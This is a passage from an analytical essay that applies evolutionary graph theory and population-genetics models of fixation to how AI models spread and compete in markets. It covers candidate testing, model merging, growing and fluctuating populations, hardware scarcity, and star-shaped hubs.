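All of this comes from metadata and documentation, not from the models' weights. Siblings may therefore look alike because a popular training tool filled in the same tags for everyone, not because their developers shared aims. About 30% of derived models have cards with wording that indicates automatically generated text. The study is good evidence that variation has a direction, but it doesn't measure whether any change helped a model gain users, so that direction may not be towards higher fitness.

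*LLM DNA* (2025) builds a family tree from distances between models' behaviour instead of relying on metadata such as release dates. The tree generally matches the order in which models appeared between 2023 and 2025, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Behaviour therefore also changes in a consistent direction over time, though the tree cannot separate the effects of developers' intentions from those of competition.

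### Testing ten candidates and releasing one

Suppose a developer makes ten candidate models and releases the one that scores highest in tests. The candidates' effects on relative fitness follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the typical candidate is no better than the current model and about one in six is at least 5% better. The largest of ten draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, so with perfect tests the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.05, or about 0.077. If test scores correlate at only 0.5 with success in the market, the expected gain is half that.

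The table gives the chance that the released model takes over a large population starting from a single copy, averaged over the effects it might have.

| Released model | Expected gain in fitness | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, untested | 0 | 2% |
| Best of ten, tests correlate 0.5 with success | 0.038 | 4% |
| Best of ten, perfect tests | 0.077 | 7% |

Perfect testing improves a new release's chance of fixation about fourfold, and imperfect testing about twofold, compared with releasing an untested candidate. The untested candidate's 2% chance comes from the half of all candidates that are better than the current model. An exactly neutral variant is a misleading baseline because untested candidates are neutral only on average. Its chance would be only 0.1% in a population of 1,000 and one in a million in a population of a million, which makes testing seem to improve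 the chance by a factor of 70 or 70,000.

Testing also reduces the number of arrivals. If the developer released all ten candidates untested, one after another, the expected number of takeovers would be about 0.19, compared with 0.07 for the single best. The average gain per takeover would be about 6% instead of 9%. In the Moran process, then, selection after release filters out many of the weaker candidates even without testing. Developers have good reason not to rely on this, since a failed release costs money and damages their reputation. They also rarely start with a single user, whereas the perfectly tested model in the table does, which is why it still fails 93% of the time.

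Better tests can raise the expected gain more than additional candidates can. With a hundred candidates instead of ten, the best lies 2.51 standard deviations above the centre. If the tests correlate 0.5 with success, the expected gain is 0.063, less than the 0.077 from ten candidates and perfect tests.

### Is design still partly blind search?

Developers often cannot foresee which changes will work, so design is arguably a blind search, like evolution. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) provides some support. Its experiments merged trained language models, which usually means averaging their weights. In every run on hard tasks, making many candidate mixtures and keeping the one with the best test score worked better than fixing a mixture in advance. In one of those runs, the fixed mixture failed badly.

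The argument correctly describes how candidates arise, but developers search among them before release, and the wider population receives only the model they select. Design therefore differs from blind search by degree, and one measure of the difference is the correlation between a candidate's test results and its success after release. At zero correlation, the released model is on average no better than a random candidate. Developers with real foresight can also raise the whole distribution of candidate quality, so that even the average candidate is an improvement.

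Neither kind of skill affects the Moran formula for fixation itself, because its derivation takes $r$ as given and uses nothing about where the variant came from. McCandlish and Stoltzfus suggest that the arrival-and-spread approach could also cover new types that enter a population by migration or infection. Design changes what goes into the calculation, namely how often variants arrive and how their values of $r$ are distributed. (The Price equation, a general accounting identity for evolution, has a separate term for offspring that differ systematically from their parents.)

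Design can also reduce variety. Many developers watch the same benchmarks, read the same papers and train on similar data, so their candidates may succeed or fail together. If the effects of the ten candidates in the example have a pairwise correlation of $c$, the expected advantage of the best over the average is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c}$. It falls from 0.077 to 0.054 at $c = 0.5$, and to 0.024 at $c = 0.9$, which is slightly less than the 0.028 expected from two independent candidates.

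Gilestro's simulations show another problem with losing variety. In one, 60 agents with 12 traits each evolved for 80 generations towards combinations of traits that worked well together. Without a rule that preserved diversity, the population settled early on a worse combination. In another, agents scored higher for agreeing with one another instead of for being right, and the population converged on a wrong answer. Gilestro points out that whoever runs a population of models also writes its fitness criterion. If developers share a flawed benchmark, designing variants more effectively will make their models converge on a bad result sooner.

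Convergence also gives drift a larger role. If two companies release nearly identical models that are both 8% better than the old one, selection favours both over the old model but neither over the other. Which one prevails then depends on chance, or on something other than the models' quality.

### Models with several parents

Merging models also breaks the assumption that every birth has a single parent. The argument that a neutral variant takes over with probability $1/N$ relies on the whole population eventually descending from one individual. A merged model has several parents, and it may get its coding ability from one and its translation ability from another. It may not fully belong to any parent's type, so the number of models of each type no longer describes the population's state. An evolutionary model that includes merging has to track each trait separately.

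Averaging can also dilute a trait that only one parent has. If one of four parents has learned a useful change, the average contains that change at a quarter of its strength. Gilestro compares this with Fleeming Jenkin's 1867 objection to Darwin that if offspring were averages of their parents, each cross would halve a rare improvement, and selection could never establish it. Biological inheritance avoids this problem because parents pass on genes whole.

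Merging models can reduce competition between useful variants. When every model has one parent, two useful variants that arise in different lineages must compete, and one is lost. A merged model can have both. Gilestro trained three specialists, on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, from the same base model and merged them. With a base of 0.5 billion parameters, the merged model scored 0.65 overall, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81. On harder tasks, merging diluted the specialists' skills. The merged model scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist, while a system that kept all three specialists and sent each question to the right one scored 0.50.

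In these experiments, conflict between the parents' behaviors ruins a merge. Gilestro trained pairs of image classifiers to give different labels to the same pictures. As the share of conflicting labels rose, the merged model's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. Classifiers that had trained for longer on different classes, with no conflict, merged without harm. Among 39 pairs of specialist language models, the number of disagreements between parents on the same questions predicted the damage moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.45), but the distance between their weights did not predict it.

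Repeated merging can be harmful even if single merges help. Gilestro followed three lineages for six generations, and each lineage learned one new skill per generation.

| Rule for merging | Accuracy after six generations |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
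| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

Lineages that could refuse a merge led early on but had no lasting advantage, because every lineage eventually learned all six skills. The early lead might matter more in a market where no developer has every skill. For now, the single-parent assumption is a fair approximation for most of Hugging Face. Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer than other ways of deriving a model, and left them out of their comparison of relatives.

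### Variants that choose whom to replace

In the Moran process, each new copy replaces a random individual, so a variant that has already spread often replaces its own kind and gains nothing. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* (Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak, 2025) studies "replacers", variants whose copies always replace a resident. One of the paper's examples is a person who spreads an opinion by talking only to those who disagree. An AI company could use a comparable strategy by offering discounts only to its rivals' customers.

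With $i$ replacers in the population, every birth among them adds to their number, while the residents still place their copies at random. A step up is therefore

$$r\,\frac{N-1}{N-i}$$

times as likely as a step down. For a lone variant this equals $r$, the same as in the ordinary process, because it has none of its own kind to avoid. The benefit grows as the variant spreads, and when one resident remains, the ratio is $r(N-1)$.

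Pecho and colleagues prove that a neutral replacer takes over a large population with probability of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$ instead of $1/N$. In a population of 1,000, that is 2.5% instead of 0.1%. A better variant's chance in a large population is still $1 - 1/r$, since most failures happen while the variant is rare and targeting gives it little help. Targeting has a larger effect on defence, because an ordinary newcomer has almost no chance of displacing replacers once they have taken over. If new variants of each kind arise rarely but equally often, replacers make up most of a large population in the long run even if they reproduce at only 37% ($1/e$) of the ordinary rate. On a ring, the threshold is 50%.

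In a market, the established company can also target its rivals' customers. If both sides do so, a variant with $i$ copies is $ri/(N-i)$ times as likely to gain a copy as to lose one, and a variant that starts from one copy takes over with probability $(r/(1+r))^{N-1}$. The table gives the chances of takeover for a neutral variant that starts from one copy.

| Who targets the other side | N = 10 | N = 100 |
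|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Only the variant | 0.224 | 0.076 |
| Only the residents | 0.0002 | practically zero |
| Both | 0.002 | practically zero |

Higher fitness barely helps a lone newcomer when it and the residents target each other. A newcomer with twice the residents' fitness ($r = 2$) has practically no chance of taking over a population of 100, whereas its chance in the ordinary Moran process would be one-half. The odds favour it only once its share of the population exceeds $1/(1+r)$, which is one-third when $r = 2$.

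## What changes when copying is almost free and the population has no fixed size?

In a population of fixed size, a variant can gain a copy only if a resident loses one. The derivation of Moran's formula can therefore describe the whole population with a single number, $i$, because there are always $N-i$ residents. It can also treat a variant that reaches $N$ copies as having taken over, because no places are left for residents. But a developer can upload a model without deleting another, and a company with spare servers can start a new copy without stopping an old one. The numbers of variants and residents can then change separately, and a variant can succeed without displacing anything.

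### Fixed size as a limiting case

Pattni, Overton and Sharkey, in *Evolutionary graph theory derived from eco-evolutionary dynamics*, let population size vary and work out the conditions under which it stays fixed. In their model, each node is a site that may be empty or hold several individuals. Births and deaths occur at separate rates and neither triggers the other, so the population can grow, shrink or go extinct.

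The next step is to add an artificial feedback of strength $c$. Individuals that share a site die $c$ times as fast as they otherwise would, and births into empty sites happen $c$ times as fast. At $c = 1$ the feedback has no effect. As $c$ tends to infinity, it immediately corrects every departure from one individual per site. If an offspring lands on an occupied site, either it or the occupant dies at once, and if an individual dies, a new offspring fills the empty site at once. Births and deaths therefore come in pairs, as in evolutionary graph theory.

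This limit produces both standard orders of events. If individuals never die of natural causes, every replacement starts with a birth, which gives birth-death updating. Death-birth updating arises when offspring cannot survive on occupied sites, because every replacement must then start with a death. If individuals can die naturally and offspring can also survive on occupied sites, the process is a mixture of the two, and natural deaths can cancel the advantage that a star network gives better variants.

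Moran's formula appears when there are no natural deaths and offspring can land on any of the $N$ sites. Suppose variants give birth at rate $r$ and residents at rate 1, and the newcomer and the occupant are equally likely to die. The number of variants then changes at the rates

$$\text{up: } ir\cdot\frac{N-i}{N}\cdot\frac12 \qquad \text{down: } (N-i)\cdot\frac{i}{N}\cdot\frac12,$$

and a step up is $r$ times as likely as a step down. Under death-birth updating, the fixation probability is slightly lower. For $r = 1.1$ in a population of ten, it is 0.142 instead of 0.148, and the difference disappears as the population grows.

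In simulations of complete and star networks, Pattni and colleagues could not distinguish the results at $c = 5{,}000$ from the limit of infinitely strong feedback. With weaker feedback, network structure had less effect on a variant's prospects. Fixation also stops being final, because the whole population can still die out by chance, so Pattni and colleagues count a variant as successful once no residents remain.

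A company whose servers are all full is close to the limit of strong feedback, since it can start a new copy only by stopping an old one. A public repository has no such feedback. Users are in between. Subscribing to a second model doesn't cancel the first subscription, but many people will eventually drop one.

### Survival without displacement

Suppose there is no feedback, and each copy of a variant produces another at rate $b$ and disappears at rate $d$. The next event for a lone copy is a birth with probability $b/(b+d)$ and a death with probability $d/(b+d)$. Write $q$ for the chance that its line eventually dies out. After a birth there are two independent lines, which both die out with probability $q^2$, so

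$$q = \frac{d}{b+d} + \frac{b}{b+d}\,q^2.$$

The solutions are $q = 1$ and $q = d/b$. If $b > d$, the extinction probability is the smaller solution, $d/b$, so the line survives with probability $1 - d/b$. For $b = 1.1$ and $d = 1$ this is 0.091, the same as the fixation probability in a large Moran population when $r = 1.1$.

The two numbers agree because, while a variant is rare in a large Moran population, nearly every copy it produces replaces a resident, and nearly every copy it loses is replaced by a resident's offspring. Its copies therefore multiply and disappear almost independently, with births $r$ times as frequent as deaths. The probability of early loss depends only on that ratio, so the result also applies to populations without a fixed size.

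In the Moran process, a variant line that escapes early loss tends to keep growing, and it displaces the residents because there are only $N$ places. Without that limit, the residents' births and deaths don't depend on the variant, so its success doesn't displace them. If 1,000 resident copies each have a birth rate of 1.05 and a death rate of 1, the chance that all their lines ever die out is $(1/1.05)^{1000}$, or less than one in a billion trillion, whether or not the variant succeeds.

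Even early loss becomes rare when the death rate is low. The table gives the chance that a line starting from one copy survives indefinitely.

| Death rate | Better model ($b = 1.1$) | Worse model ($b = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 89% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At a death rate of 1, only the better model can survive in the long run. At 0.1, the two models are almost equally likely to survive. If nobody ever deletes a file, every model survives, however bad it is, and selection can affect only how many copies or descendants each model has.

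Hugging Face is close to this extreme. Gilestro reports that the site had passed three million models by 2026, most of them fine-tunes, distillations or merges of a few base models.

If nothing is ever deleted, no new type can reach fixation, because the founding type is always present. *Quantifying Clonal and Subclonal Passenger Mutations in Cancer Evolution* shows this for a tumour that grows from a single cell. If cells do die, a later mutation can end up in every cell, because all the cells without it may die while the tumour is still small. For mutations that don't affect growth, this becomes more likely as the death rate approaches the birth rate. When the death rate is 72% of the birth rate, the first mutation to found a lasting line has about a 4% chance of ending up in every cell. At 96% the chance is 27%, and at 99% it is about 60%.

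A model can also keep gaining copies while its share of the population falls towards zero. This happens if an old model starts with 900 copies and grows by 50% a year, while a new one starts with 100 copies and doubles every year.

| Year | Old model's copies | New model's copies | Old model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 5 | 6,800 | 3,200 | 68% |
| 10 | 52,000 | 102,000 | 34% |
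| 20 | 3.0 million | 105 million | 3% |
| 30 | 173 million | 107 billion | 0.2% |

The old model has more copies every year, and its risk of dying out keeps falling. A chart of market shares would still look as if the new model were displacing it, because shares always add up to 100%. The old model loses copies only if its share shrinks faster than the total grows.

This difference is large at the current pace of growth. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power alone. If companies used all of this capacity, a model whose share fell from 50% to 11% over the year would still do as much work as before.

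### How growth changes a variant's chances

Otto and Whitlock (1997), in *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size*, work out what growth does to a new variant. Their population changes generation by generation, and a variant with advantage $s$ leaves $1+s$ copies on average, with random variation around that number. In a large population of constant size, its chance of lasting success is about $2s$. (The Moran process gives about $s$, because individuals in it differ more in how many copies they leave.)

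If the population grows by a fraction $g$ each generation, the average resident leaves $1+g$ copies. The variant leaves $(1+s)(1+g)$ on average, which is about $1+s+g$ when both numbers are small. Growth therefore adds to the variant's apparent advantage and raises its chance of success from about $2s$ to about $2(s+g)$.

| Advantage $s$ | Constant size | Growing 1% per generation | Shrinking 1% per generation |
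|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.2% | none |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | none |
| 5% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 7.5% |

Growth adds about two percentage points in each row. That is an elevenfold increase for the weakest variant but makes little difference for the strongest. In the shrinking population, a variant with a 1% advantage leaves slightly less than one copy of itself on average, so its line eventually disappears. A variant can still do well if the cause of the decline spares it. In Otto and Whitlock's example, an insect that resists a new pesticide can increase in number while the rest of the population collapses.

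Fixation can be defined as having descendants after a very long time. In a population that never stops growing, a variant that meets this definition has only survived, in the same sense as in the formula $1 - d/b$, and the residents can have descendants too. The variant displaces them only if some limit eventually stops the growth.

Otto and Whitlock also simulated finite populations, starting each run with one variant among 100 individuals and stopping when the variant had taken over or disappeared. They ran each case a million times.

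| Population size | Variant 1% better | Variant 1% worse |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 2.3% | 0.30% |
| Doubles to 200 after ten generations | 3.7% | 0.09% |
| Halves to 50 after ten generations | 1.6% | 0.57% |

Growth makes takeover more likely for the better variant and less likely for the worse one, because chance has less influence in a larger population. If growth never stops, a slightly worse variant can survive because it still leaves more than one copy of itself on average, but surviving doesn't bring it closer to taking over.

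AI populations grow much faster than the populations in these calculations. If the number of running agents grows in line with Li's estimate and a generation lasts a month, the population grows by about 13.6% per generation. That is too fast for the approximation $2(s+g)$, but the exact equation still works. A variant with a 5% advantage has a 30% chance of long-term survival, one with a 1% advantage has 24%, and a neutral one has 23%. At constant size, the chances would be 9%, 2% and practically zero. Survival is therefore weak evidence of a model's quality in a market that grows this fast.

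Growth usually slows as a population nears some ceiling, $K$. If $g$ is the growth rate while the population is small and $N$ is its current size, Otto and Whitlock find a chance of success of about

$$\frac{2sK(s+g)}{sK+gN}.$$

With $s = 0.01$ and $g = 0.05$, a variant that appears when the population is at 1% of its ceiling has an 11% chance of fixation. The chance is 8% at a tenth of the ceiling, 3.4% at half, and back to 2% at the ceiling. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* notes that the formula requires a large population and values of $s$ and $g$ below 0.1.

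The same model therefore has a much better chance if its developer launches it early, while the population is small. In biology, a small population also produces few variants, which offsets this benefit, but the number of new models developers produce doesn't depend on the size of the market.

All of these calculations use a growth rate that does not depend on the population's makeup. Joshi and colleagues argue that population size itself evolves, because it can depend on which types are common. AI models fit this description well. A more useful model attracts people who had never used AI, and its revenue pays for more servers. The growth rate then depends on how far that model has spread, so a fixed $g$ cannot describe it.

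### Populations whose size fluctuates

Otto and Whitlock show that when a population's size fluctuates quickly, a new variant's chance of success is about $2s\tilde N/N$, where $N$ is the population's size when the variant appears and $\tilde N$ is the harmonic mean of the population's sizes over time. The harmonic mean gives most weight to the smallest values, so for a fleet that alternates between 1,000 and 9,000 copies, it is 1,800, while the ordinary average is 5,000.

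In this fleet, a variant with a 1% advantage has a 3.6% chance of succeeding if it starts when there are 1,000 copies, but only 0.4% if it starts when there are 9,000, because most of those copies will soon disappear. If variants appear in proportion to the number of copies, as in biology, useful ones succeed as often as they would in a constant population of 1,800. Snowshoe hares in the Yukon are a real example of a fluctuating population, with numbers that typically rise and crash every eight to eleven years. Otto and Whitlock estimate that useful mutations in the hares establish themselves about a quarter as often as in a constant population of the same average size.

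The harmonic mean works only if a full cycle is much shorter than $1/s$ generations, or 100 generations in the example. In slower cycles, a variant does better if it appears while the population is growing and worse if it appears while the population is shrinking. The calculation also assumes that a type with no running copies can never return. A company that keeps a model's file can restart the model at almost no cost, so shutting down servers overnight doesn't necessarily eliminate any version.

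Small random fluctuations around a stable population size change the theory's results less. *Population Genetics with Fluctuating Population Sizes* (Chotibut and Nelson, 2016) models two competing types whose numbers vary separately, while crowding keeps the total near $N$. If both types grow equally fast when there is plenty of room and compete equally when there isn't, each takes over with a probability equal to its starting share, so this neutral result doesn't require a strictly fixed size.

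Suppose one type grows faster when there is room, but neither has an advantage once the population is full. Chotibut and Nelson find that fluctuations then favour the slower-growing type. When the population is full, births and deaths balance for both types, but the faster-growing type has more of each, so its numbers fluctuate more. This lowers its expected share, because gaining copies raises its share by less than losing the same number lowers it. If a type has 50 of 100 places and gains ten copies while the other type stays the same, its share rises by 4.5 percentage points, to 60 out of 110. If it loses ten, its share falls by 5.6 points, to 40 out of 90.

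By the same logic, of two equally good AI services, the one with more sign-ups and more cancellations would tend to lose share to the one with steadier customers. This bias and drift both shrink in proportion to $1/N$, so the bias still matters relative to drift in large populations. But in a market with millions of users, even a tiny real advantage would outweigh the bias.

Larger swings in population size give chance more influence whenever the population is small. Mobilia (2026), in *Dynamics of fluctuating populations in multi-state switching environments*, studies two strains of microbes that share a population ceiling, which moves at random between lean and rich levels. In one example, the ceiling moves between 50, 250 and 450, the strains start with equal numbers, and the slower one has a 2% disadvantage. Moran's formula gives the slower strain a 38% chance of taking over if the population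 stays at 50, 7% at 250, and 1% at 450. Its chance of taking over therefore depends heavily on how long the lean periods last.

Mobilia uses the Moran process as an approximation when the ceiling is constant. This works because a population reaches its ceiling quickly, while a small advantage changes each type's share slowly. For AI models, the ceiling moves. In the earlier example, the new model has a 10% advantage and needs 46 months to spread from a tenth of users to nine-tenths. If capacity continued to grow 4.6-fold a year, it would grow about 350-fold in that time. A fixed size is a reasonable approximation only when one model displaces another within weeks.

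### What is scarce instead

Copying a model's file costs almost nothing, but running it takes hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, whose compressed weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, so 26 copies would nearly fill it and leave little room for users' data. Once every rack is full, one model can run more copies only if another runs fewer, as in a Moran process.

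It is less clear how close the world's AI hardware is to full capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6. The lower figure is for requests with very long texts, which are typical of AI agents. Epoch AI estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, so even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months. Epoch AI describes these estimates as highly uncertain.

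More recent figures also suggest that hardware is scarce. Li's figure for growth in agent capacity, 4.6-fold, is higher than the 3.4-fold in this estimate but well below tenfold. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for chips still exceeded supply in November 2026.

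The number of individuals can vary even when the amount of hardware is fixed, because models differ in how much they need. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on models that need less hardware. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper limit at nearly two billion.

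Suppose a data centre can run 100 large agents or 1,000 small ones. If its operator replaces ten large agents with 100 small ones, the population grows from 100 to 190. The small agents are now 53% of the population but use only 10% of the hardware. The Moran process treats every individual as taking up one place, so it could describe shares of the hardware more easily than shares of the agents.

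Money limits the use of models in a similar way. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. An engineer who split the money equally would get 83% of the tokens from Kimi. With a fixed budget, a dollar spent on one model can't be spent on the other, but the total number of tokens can still rise or fall. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, which also loosens this limit.

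Users' time is the scarce resource that comes closest to a fixed population. The day has a fixed number of hours, and an hour spent talking to one chatbot is usually an hour not spent talking to another. Agents that work unattended avoid most of this limit. Li and Bye expect that such agents could easily log more hours than all American knowledge workers do today, and ask whether there will be enough work for them. If there isn't, agents will compete for tasks someone will pay for.

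Two models displace each other only if they need the same scarce resource. A small model that runs on a phone takes no memory from a large one in a data centre, though both may compete for the same person's time. A shortage can also change which models spread, even if the models themselves don't change. Epoch AI expects that if computing power runs short, the price of the most capable models will rise and everyday users will move to smaller, cheaper ones. The smaller models' relative fitness would then rise, and it could fall again once companies had built more hardware.

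## Do central hubs still help better models spread?

The best-known result of evolutionary graph theory is that a star, a network with a single central hub, helps better variants spread. The market for AI models also has hubs, such as Hugging Face and model routers, which send a user's request to one of many models through a single interface. These hubs may not favour better models in the same way, because the result assumes that each replacement begins with a birth, that the first copy of a variant appears at a random node, and that the hub holds one type at a time. The result also doesn't cover how long fixation takes.

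### The order of events

Among users, a replacement can start with a birth, when someone who likes a model talks a friend into switching to it, or with a death, when someone drops a model and then looks at what their friends use.

In a star with a hub and 100 leaves, each step of birth-death updating picks a parent from all 101 individuals with probability proportional to fitness. If the parent is on a leaf, its copy always replaces the hub's occupant, because a leaf has no other neighbour. If the parent is in the hub, its copy replaces the occupant of a random leaf. When all individuals are equally fit, 100 copies enter the hub, on average, for every copy that goes out.

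Under death-birth updating, each step begins with the death of one of the 101 individuals, chosen without regard to fitness. If a leaf becomes vacant, a copy of the hub's occupant fills it, whatever that occupant's fitness, because no other individual can compete for the place. If the hub becomes vacant, all 100 leaves compete for it in proportion to fitness. Fitness therefore matters in only one step out of 101, and the hub's occupant fills a hundred vacancies on average before it dies.

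De Souza and Neves explain the difference in terms of influence: the leaves control the hub under birth-death updating, and the hub controls the leaves under death-birth updating. Their exact formulas give these fixation probabilities for the star with 101 nodes:

| Where the first copy appears | Birth-death, $r = 1$ | Birth-death, $r = 1.1$ | Death-birth, $r = 1$ | Death-birth, $r = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
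| Hub | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.523 |
| A leaf | 0.0100 | 0.172 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| A random node | 0.0099 | 0.170 | 0.0099 | 0.011 |
| No network, 101 individuals | 0.0099 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.090 |

A star graph nearly doubles the fixation chance of a better variant that starts at a random node under birth-death updating, but cuts that chance by almost nine-tenths under death-birth updating, where the better variant is hardly more likely to fix than a neutral one.

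The same reversal occurs on most irregular networks. In *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics*, Hindersin and Traulsen (2015) generated random networks of up to 14 nodes in which every possible two-way link existed with the same probability. For several values of $r$ between 0.75 and 1.75, they compared the fixation probability of a variant starting at a random node with that in an unstructured population under the same update rule. Under birth-death updating, nearly all the networks whose nodes differed in how often neighbours replace them were amplifiers. Under death-birth updating, they found no amplifiers, and nearly all of these networks were suppressors.

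The exception was the ring of four nodes, which under death-birth updating makes both better and worse variants less likely to take over. One-way links make amplifiers even rarer. Hindersin and Traulsen found many suppressors among graphs with such links, even under birth-death updating.

Most of these effects are small, and they may disappear in large networks. *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (Dew and Overton, 2025) cites a 2014 study by Adlam and Nowak in which fixation probabilities on large random networks approached the value for an unstructured population. The same happened in simulations of scale-free networks, where a few nodes have very many links. The star keeps its strong effect at any size because a single node stands between all the others. A market with several large hubs and many direct links between users might behave like an unstructured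 population.

Models of users who copy one another are closer to death-birth updating. Hindersin and Traulsen point out that death-birth updating becomes an imitation rule if an individual can also keep its own type. A random individual then either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, in proportion to fitness. The Fermi rule, in which a random user compares results with a random contact, has a similar effect on a star. Leaves can copy only the hub, so even a better model that starts at a random node becomes less likely to take over as the star grows, with its chance falling towards zero. A star therefore makes it harder for better models to spread if users choose models by imitation.

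### How much natural death it takes

Real markets probably contain both kinds of replacement, so it matters how many replacements must start with a death before a star stops helping better models spread. Dew and Overton answer this with the model in which births and deaths have separate rates and strong feedback keeps one individual at each node. They give residents a birth rate of 1 and all individuals the same natural death rate, $\delta$. At $\delta = 0$ the model reproduces birth-death updating, and as $\delta$ grows it approaches death-birth updating. The star changes from an amplifier to a suppressor at a critical value of $\delta$ between these extremes.

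For a better variant on a large star, they find that

$$\rho_{\text{star}}-\rho_{\text{complete}} \approx -\frac{4\delta(r-1)}{r(r+4\delta)}$$

when $\delta$ is well above $1/\sqrt{N}$. The difference is negative, so the star is a suppressor. Dew and Overton therefore take $1/\sqrt{N}$ as an upper bound on the critical rate. For a star of 10,000 nodes the bound is 0.01, or one natural death for every hundred births. The switch can come earlier than this. For a large star, their formulas put it near $\sqrt{r/(8N)}$, which is about 0.004 for 10,000 nodes and a 10% advantage.

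The bound falls as the star grows because the hub rarely reproduces. In a star of 10,000 nodes, only about one birth in 10,000 happens in the hub, so even a low rate of natural death on the leaves lets the hub's occupant take over many more leaves than it does through its own births. It takes over the leaves emptied by death regardless of its fitness.

In an unstructured population the fixation probability is about $1 - 1/r$, so the formula gives $(r-1)/(r+4\delta)$ for the star. For a 10% advantage on a very large star, this means:

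| Natural deaths per birth | Fixation probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.174 |
| 0.01 | 0.088 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.020 |
| Unstructured population, for comparison | 0.091 |

A very small share of natural deaths is enough to remove the star's advantage, but it takes a much larger share to turn the star into a strong suppressor. In simulations with $N$ = 4 to 50 nodes and a variant with three times the residents' fitness, the star always lost its advantage at a share below $1/\sqrt{N}$. The analysis covers only stars and only better variants.

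In a market, natural death corresponds to a user giving up a model for reasons unrelated to its competitors, such as an employer's contract ending or a new phone not supporting the old app. Suppose each user recommends a model to a contact once a month and loses their current model for such a reason once every two years. Then $\delta$ is 1/24, or about 0.04, which exceeds $1/\sqrt{N}$ on any star with more than 576 nodes. These rates are only illustrative, but a market would need unusually loyal users to stay below the threshold.

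A provider that withdraws a model also creates vacancies, but this fits the calculation less well. In the calculation, individuals die independently and at the same rate for both types, whereas a withdrawal removes one type from all its users at once. If the withdrawn model is the only resident, a competitor could take over in a single day, without the gradual spread that the theory describes.

### Choosing where to launch

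Amplifiers and suppressors are defined by the chance of takeover averaged over random starting nodes. But a developer chooses where to release a model, so the relevant number is the chance of takeover from that node, which varies widely on a star. A neutral variant that starts in the hub of the 101-node star takes over with probability 1/10,001 under birth-death updating and 1/2 under death-birth updating.

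Both numbers follow from giving each node a value such that, for a neutral variant, the total value of the nodes it holds stays the same on average. The fixation probability is then the starting node's share of the total value. Under birth-death updating, a given leaf's copy enters the hub 100 times as often as the hub's copy enters that leaf. For gains and losses to balance, the hub must be worth only 1/100 of a leaf, so its share is

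$$\frac{1/100}{100+1/100} = \frac{1}{10{,}001}.$$

Under death-birth updating, copies go from the hub to a given leaf 100 times as often as in the other direction. The hub is therefore worth as much as 100 leaves, which gives it 100/200, or half, of the total value. On any network with two-way, equally weighted links, a node's value is proportional to its number of neighbours under death-birth updating and inversely proportional to it under birth-death updating.

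Where a variant starts can matter more than its fitness. Under death-birth updating, a variant with half the residents' fitness has a 34% chance of taking over the 101-node star if it starts in the hub, but almost no chance in an unstructured population of the same size. Under birth-death updating, a variant with twice the residents' fitness has only a 1.5% chance if it starts in the hub, compared with 75% if it starts in a leaf.

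In a market with both kinds of replacement, the hub's value depends on the mixture. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process*, study a process in which each step follows birth-death updating with a fixed probability and death-birth updating otherwise. Their formula gives a neutral variant in the hub of the 101-node star these chances:

| Share of steps in which the birth comes first | Chance from the hub |
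|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0% | 50% |

Brewster and colleagues prove that when the two orders are equally common, the chance is exactly $1/N$ from every node on any connected network with two-way, equally weighted links. This is because the hub's advantage under one order cancels its disadvantage under the other.

A developer who doesn't know the mixture cannot find a single launch site that is good under both pure orders. Svoboda, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process*, prove that no starting node gives a neutral variant a better than $1/N$ chance of taking over under both. The product of a node's two chances is at most $1/N^2$, so if one is above $1/N$, the other is below it. This applies only to a single starting node. On some networks, a variant that starts at two well-chosen nodes has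 a better than $2/N$ chance under both orders.

Releasing more copies also helps. A neutral variant's chances from separate nodes add up, so starting on 50 leaves under birth-death updating gives it about the same 50% chance as starting on the hub alone under death-birth updating.

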